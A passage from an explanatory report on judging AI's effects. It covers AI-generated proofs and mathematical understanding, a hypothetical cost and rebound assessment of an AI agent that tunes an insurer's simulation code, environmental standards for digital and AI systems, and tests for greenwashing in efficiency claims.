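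Part of this dispute is about facts. Suppose the mathematicians in one field used to prove ten theorems a year and came to understand all ten. With AI they get 300 proofs a year and have time to understand 15. Understanding has risen by half, so AI has helped even by the medallists' standard, though far less than the 30-fold rise in proofs. If students stop entering the field and the remaining mathematicians can understand only five, understanding has halved, even though the field still gets 30 times as many proofs. Researchers could find out which is happening by checking, a few years after each proof, how many people can explain it or have used its ideas.

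The remaining disagreement is about goals. Someone who values truth for its own sake could accept all those figures and still count the 285 undigested proofs as a gain. So a funder or university has to say what it is paying for before anyone can judge whether AI helped. Many have already answered in practice. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, notes that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists, and he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

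Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, thinks institutions can deepen human understanding even as AI transforms research. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a new proof has traditionally earned. That would bring part of what the medallists value inside the boundary. It would also create another score to optimize, and a mathematician could ask an AI to write the explanations. A hiring committee that adopted the idea would still need to find out whether readers understood the mathematics any better.

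## Carry out and report a complete assessment

Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on computing. Its analysts set prices using 10,000 storm-damage simulations a year, which cost $250 each and account for $2.5 million of that spending. An AI agent rewrites the simulation code and picks cheaper machines, cutting the cost of each simulation by 40%, to $150. The vendor says the agent saves the insurer $1 million a year. This example is hypothetical, but assessing a real claim would take the same steps.

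### From the claim to a verdict

The vendor counted only the computing that the simulations use. The agent itself costs $150,000 a year to run. Setting it up cost $300,000, or $100,000 a year over the three years the insurer expects to use it. Engineers spend $200,000 worth of time a year reviewing its changes. Another team, which looks after the insurer's shared data, has to adapt its programs whenever the agent changes a file format, and that costs $120,000. Because simulations are cheaper, the analysts also run 2,000 more of them a year.

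| Step | Change | Net per year | Decision the net figure serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% off $2.5 million | | $1,000,000 | Which tool cuts the simulations' own cost most? |
| Running the agent | −$150,000 | $850,000 | Which tool is cheapest to use, if the insurer has already set them all up? |
| One-off work, spread over three years | −$100,000 | $750,000 | Which tool is cheapest to introduce, if all need the same review? |
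| Engineers' review | −$200,000 | $550,000 | Should the team adopt the agent, judging by its own budget? |
| Extra work for the data team | −$120,000 | $430,000 | Should the insurer adopt it, if use stays the same? |
| 2,000 extra simulations at $150 | −$300,000 | $130,000 | How much less should the insurer expect to spend? |
| Value of the extra simulations | +$400,000 | $530,000 | Is the insurer better off overall? |

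If use grows by a fraction *g*, spending falls by $430,000 − $1,500,000 × *g*, which reaches zero when *g* is about 29%. For a 40% saving, the rebound formula given earlier puts the break-even point at 67% growth. The break-even point is lower here because the agent's costs and the extra staff work offset $570,000 of the saving.

The last row values the extra simulations the same way as the household's extra hours of cooling. With a straight demand line, the simulations are worth $200 each on average, midway between the old and new costs, or $400,000 in all. They cost $300,000, so the insurer gains $100,000 from them. If use grew by 29%, the insurer would spend as much as before but be about $573,000 better off.

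That reasoning works only if the analysts weigh the cost. If their department doesn't pay for computing, they may run simulations that are worth less than $150. If the extra simulations were worthless, the benefit would drop back to $130,000.

The insurer's accounts may show none of these figures. Salaried staff do the review and the data team's extra work, so the insurer pays them the same either way. With the set-up cost spread over three years, recorded spending would fall by $450,000, and the other $320,000 would be work those staff no longer had time to do.

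### What would change the answer

If use stays the same, the agent pays for itself as long as it cuts the simulations' cost by more than 23%. If use grows by 20%, it has to cut the cost by more than about 36% to reduce spending. If the vendor measured a 40% cut on unusually favourable simulations but the typical cut was 35%, the insurer would spend $20,000 more than before with that growth in use.

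The baseline matters as much. If the insurer's engineers would have tuned the code anyway and cut its cost by 17%, the insurer would have saved about $430,000 without the agent. The agent would then save only what the insurer would have paid the engineers for the tuning.

The three-year life is also a forecast. If the insurer replaces its simulation software after one year, the whole $300,000 set-up cost falls in that year and the $430,000 becomes $230,000. Once the insurer has paid for the set-up, though, it should ignore that cost when deciding whether to keep the agent. Leaving it out adds $100,000 a year to every figure from the third row down.

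### A reporting template

The template below puts these choices where a reader can check them. The entries are for the storm simulations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cuts the cost of storm simulations by 40%, or $1.0 million a year. |
| Functional unit | One storm simulation, finished overnight and as accurate as before |
| Baseline | Last year's code and machines, which nobody had planned to tune |
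| Inclusions | Computing for the simulations, the agent's running and set-up costs, engineers' review, the data team's extra work |
| Exclusions, with largest plausible size | Faults that the reviewers missed, $90,000 a year; higher storage and network charges, $60,000 a year; emissions, probably down by about 5% of the computing total |
| Affected parties | Engineers, the data team, analysts, and policyholders if prices change |
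| Period | Three years from set-up |
| Rebound assumption | 20% more simulations; anything from 10% to 35% is plausible |
| What would reverse the verdict | On adopting the agent: a true cut below 23%, or a baseline in which engineers would have cut the cost by 17%. On lower spending: growth above 29% |

The exclusions total at most $150,000. That is well below $430,000, so by the stopping rule the insurer knows enough to adopt the agent. But it is more than $130,000, so the insurer can't yet promise lower spending. It could start by checking the storage and network bills, which would take an afternoon. The growth forecast matters more, because spending would fall by $280,000 if use grew by 10% and rise by $95,000 if it grew by 35%.

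The emissions entry is a rough guess, but more useful than "not estimated". Even after the growth in use, the simulations need 28% less computing than before, a saving equal to 7% of the insurer's total. Running the agent offsets 1.5 percentage points of that 7%. The estimate assumes that energy use follows spending and that the electricity is as clean as before, but the agent may have found cheaper machines in a region that burns more coal. The entry also leaves out the training of the agent's model. The vendor could use the tiers that Bashir and colleagues proposed to say how much of that training it has counted.

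### What ISO 14044 requires of public comparisons

ISO 14044 is the international standard for life-cycle assessment. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2025), a draft national standard, adopts its text unchanged. The strictest rules cover "comparative assertions", meaning environmental claims that one product, which can be software or a service, is better than or as good as a competing product with the same function. A vendor who advertised that its agent harmed the environment less than a rival's would have to follow these rules. They don't apply to the insurer's $430,000 figure, which is internal and isn't an environmental claim.

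Both products must have the same functional unit and equivalent boundaries, data quality and allocation rules, and the report must identify any differences. An assessor may leave out a process only if doing so doesn't significantly change the conclusions, which is close to the stopping rule. For a public comparison, the assessor must compare the products one type of impact at a time, without combining climate, water and other impacts into a single weighted score. Even then, the impact results alone can't support a public claim that one product is better for the environment overall.

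A panel of at least three people has to review the study. Whoever commissioned the study picks an independent outside expert to chair the panel. Competitors, campaign groups and affected industries may also be members, but the standard doesn't require the panel to include any of them.

Such studies typically leave out economic and social effects, so an assessor could follow every rule and never ask about the data team. The standard also lets assessors use either an attributional or a consequential approach. Weidema (2018), in *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044*, records a proposal that every study should state and justify its approach, but progress on it halted at a meeting in Berlin. According to Weidema, a consequential comparison of products with different prices implicitly includes some rebound, namely the first effects of spending the price difference,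 but not later changes in consumption. Two vendors could therefore both comply with the standard while only one counted any rebound.

### Two standards for digital technology and AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, covers indirect effects in Recommendation L.1480. It approved the current version, *Enabling the Net Zero transition*, in July 2025. An assessor compares emissions over the same period with and without a digital technology, and sorts the effects into three orders. First-order effects come from making, running and disposing of the technology. Second-order effects come from using it, and higher-order effects come from changes in consumption and ways of life, including rebound. Orange, a telecoms company whose staff helped draft the method, gives remote working as an example in *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts, including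 the rebound effect*. It classes less commuting as a second-order effect and working from a second home as a higher-order one.

AIOTI's *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), an industry group's guide to the method, describes three depths of assessment:

- Tier 1 assesses higher-order effects, in numbers if the assessor can do so robustly and in words if not.
- Tier 2 identifies those effects without estimating their size.
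- Tier 3 only recommends identifying them, and the method itself doesn't consider this tier rigorous.

Orange adds that only results from the deepest tier are fit to share externally, and only after a third party has reviewed them. AIOTI used Tier 3 in its worked examples of bolt monitoring in wind turbines and visual inspection in factories.

The first version of the method (ITU, 2022) is also useful because it distinguishes actual cuts in emissions from smaller increases, which companies often report in the same words. It also gives guidance on the emissions that result when people spend the money a technology saves them. But L.1480 covers only greenhouse gases. It also concerns effects on other sectors, so it would suit the bus depot's charging scheduler better than an agent that tunes computing.

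ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (ES 204 135, 2026) applies both kinds of method to AI. ETSI, a European standards body, put this final draft to a vote of its members in April. An assessor can compare an AI system with another one or with a system that doesn't use AI. Either way, the assessor must report training separately from use, and must divide the impact of training a shared model by the estimated number of requests and of models built on it. Climate change is the only type of impact that every study has to cover. Where electricity use is significant, ETSI prefers market-based emission figures to location-based ones.

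The weakest part is the functional unit. ETSI says it should include quality, but its example for text generation is a number of tokens, and ETSI acknowledges in an annex that this leaves quality out because quality is hard to define. Suppose one coding agent writes a working program using 1 million tokens and 1 kWh, and another uses 3 million tokens and 1.5 kWh for the same job. Per token, the second agent looks twice as efficient, though it uses 50% more energy. For images, ETSI treats the number of bytes as covering quality in the same annex, but a picture of the wrong thing can take up as many bytes as a picture of the right one.

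The draft is stronger on indirect effects. It follows L.1480 but adds that the baseline must be credible and up to date. If the baseline is past practice, somebody must have observed what the users did before they had the AI. The assessor must also show that the study doesn't cover only favourable effects. A worked example about programmers who start using AI lists effects including security flaws found late, new testing habits, changes in workload and a gradual loss of skill in coding without AI. The insurer's data team would appear on such a list, but its $120,000 of extra work wouldn't count towards the total, which covers only greenhouse gases.

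| Item | ISO 14044, for public comparisons | L.1480, Tier 1 | ES 204 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Same for both products | Required | Required, but the text example omits quality |
| Baseline | The competing product | The same activity without the technology | Another AI system, a non-AI system or earlier practice |
| Rebound | No explicit rule | Assess, in numbers if robust | Follow L.1480 and keep monitoring |
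| Money, working time, skills | Typically left out | Left out of the total | List, but leave out of the total |

All three call for sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes with the assumptions, but none specifically calls for reporting the point at which the verdict reverses. That point may be the most useful figure for a reader who disagrees with an assumption, because it shows whether the disagreement matters. The template doesn't include outside review. An insurer deciding for itself can manage without it, but a vendor who publishes the $1.0 million figure should have to let others check it.

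### Five tests for a published claim

*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) offers five tests for deciding when someone has stretched a real efficiency gain into an unsupported claim of sustainability. One example is Google's report that it gets over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as it did five years earlier. But Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The table applies the tests to the sixfold claim.

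| Test | Question | Answer for Google's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Is it about a ratio or a total? | A ratio; the total rose. |
| Boundary | What counts as the system? | Electricity used in computing, without water or the manufacture of chips |
| Reinvestment | What happened to the savings? | Computing grew faster than efficiency, but the claim doesn't show how much of that growth efficiency caused. |
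| Burden shifting | Did the burden fall or move? | Unknown; replacing machines early would raise the ratio and move some of the burden to chip factories. |
| Governance | What ensures that savings lower total demand? | Nothing in the claim |

Gujral and colleagues judge Google's wider sustainability reporting and say it fails the tests for metric, boundary and governance. They don't list the other two tests, where the evidence is hardest to get. The published figures leave the reinvestment question open, since by a rough calculation they fit any rebound from zero to about 190%. A sixfold efficiency gain over five years is about 43% a year. If 2024 was a typical year, energy per unit of computing fell by 30% and the amount of computing rose by about 82%. If all that growth would have happened anyway, the rebound was zero, and without the efficiency gain Google would have needed 82% more electricity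 instead of 27% more. If efficiency caused all the growth, the rebound was about 190%.

Gujral and colleagues find that Microsoft reported lower emissions from its own operations and purchased energy while its total emissions rose. The burden-shifting test is meant to catch such cases, which the metric test alone might miss.

### Is the burden of proof fair?

Gujral and colleagues want anyone who advocates building more data centres to prove that this reduces total burdens across the whole system. That standard is too strict for a claim about efficiency alone. The cost of a storm simulation fell by 40% whether the analysts run more simulations or fewer, and the vendor who reports that fall has promised nothing about the total. No ratio could pass the metric test, because passing requires evidence that totals fell.

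The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. In its main text, a claim that fails the first three tests can still be a valid claim about efficiency, and it counts as greenwashing only if it also fails the other two while presenting the system as sustainable. That rule is better than the one implied by the caption to the list of tests, which is that a claim has to pass the first three even to support efficiency.

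Demanding a falling total has two further problems. First, the trend in a total doesn't show what effect efficiency had, as the range from 0% to 190% illustrates. Second, the tests count only burdens. The insurer's extra simulations use electricity, but they may help it set fairer prices, and a test that ignores that benefit would count all growth as failure.

The case for a heavy burden of proof is that the company has meter readings that the people living near its data centres lack. A ratio in a sustainability report can also lead readers to conclude more than it shows, even if every word is true. Printing the total next to the ratio takes almost no effort and removes most of that risk. Outsiders can make the calculation above because Google reported its 27% rise.

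A fairer rule would match the proof to the claim. A vendor who says "40% cheaper per simulation" should show that the simulations were equally good and the baseline was fair. A vendor who says "you will spend less" should also estimate growth in use. A company that asks for permission to build because its growth is sustainable should face all five tests, since it is asking other people to accept the burden.

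Even then, a company can't easily pass the governance test alone, because the binding limits it requires usually come from governments. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes rules in Ireland that partly meet it. New data centres there must provide generation or storage to match the capacity they request from the grid, and develop additional renewable supply. These rules are firmer than a voluntary pledge, but they don't cap total use. Data centres took 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and their share could reach 31% by 2034 under contracts already signed.
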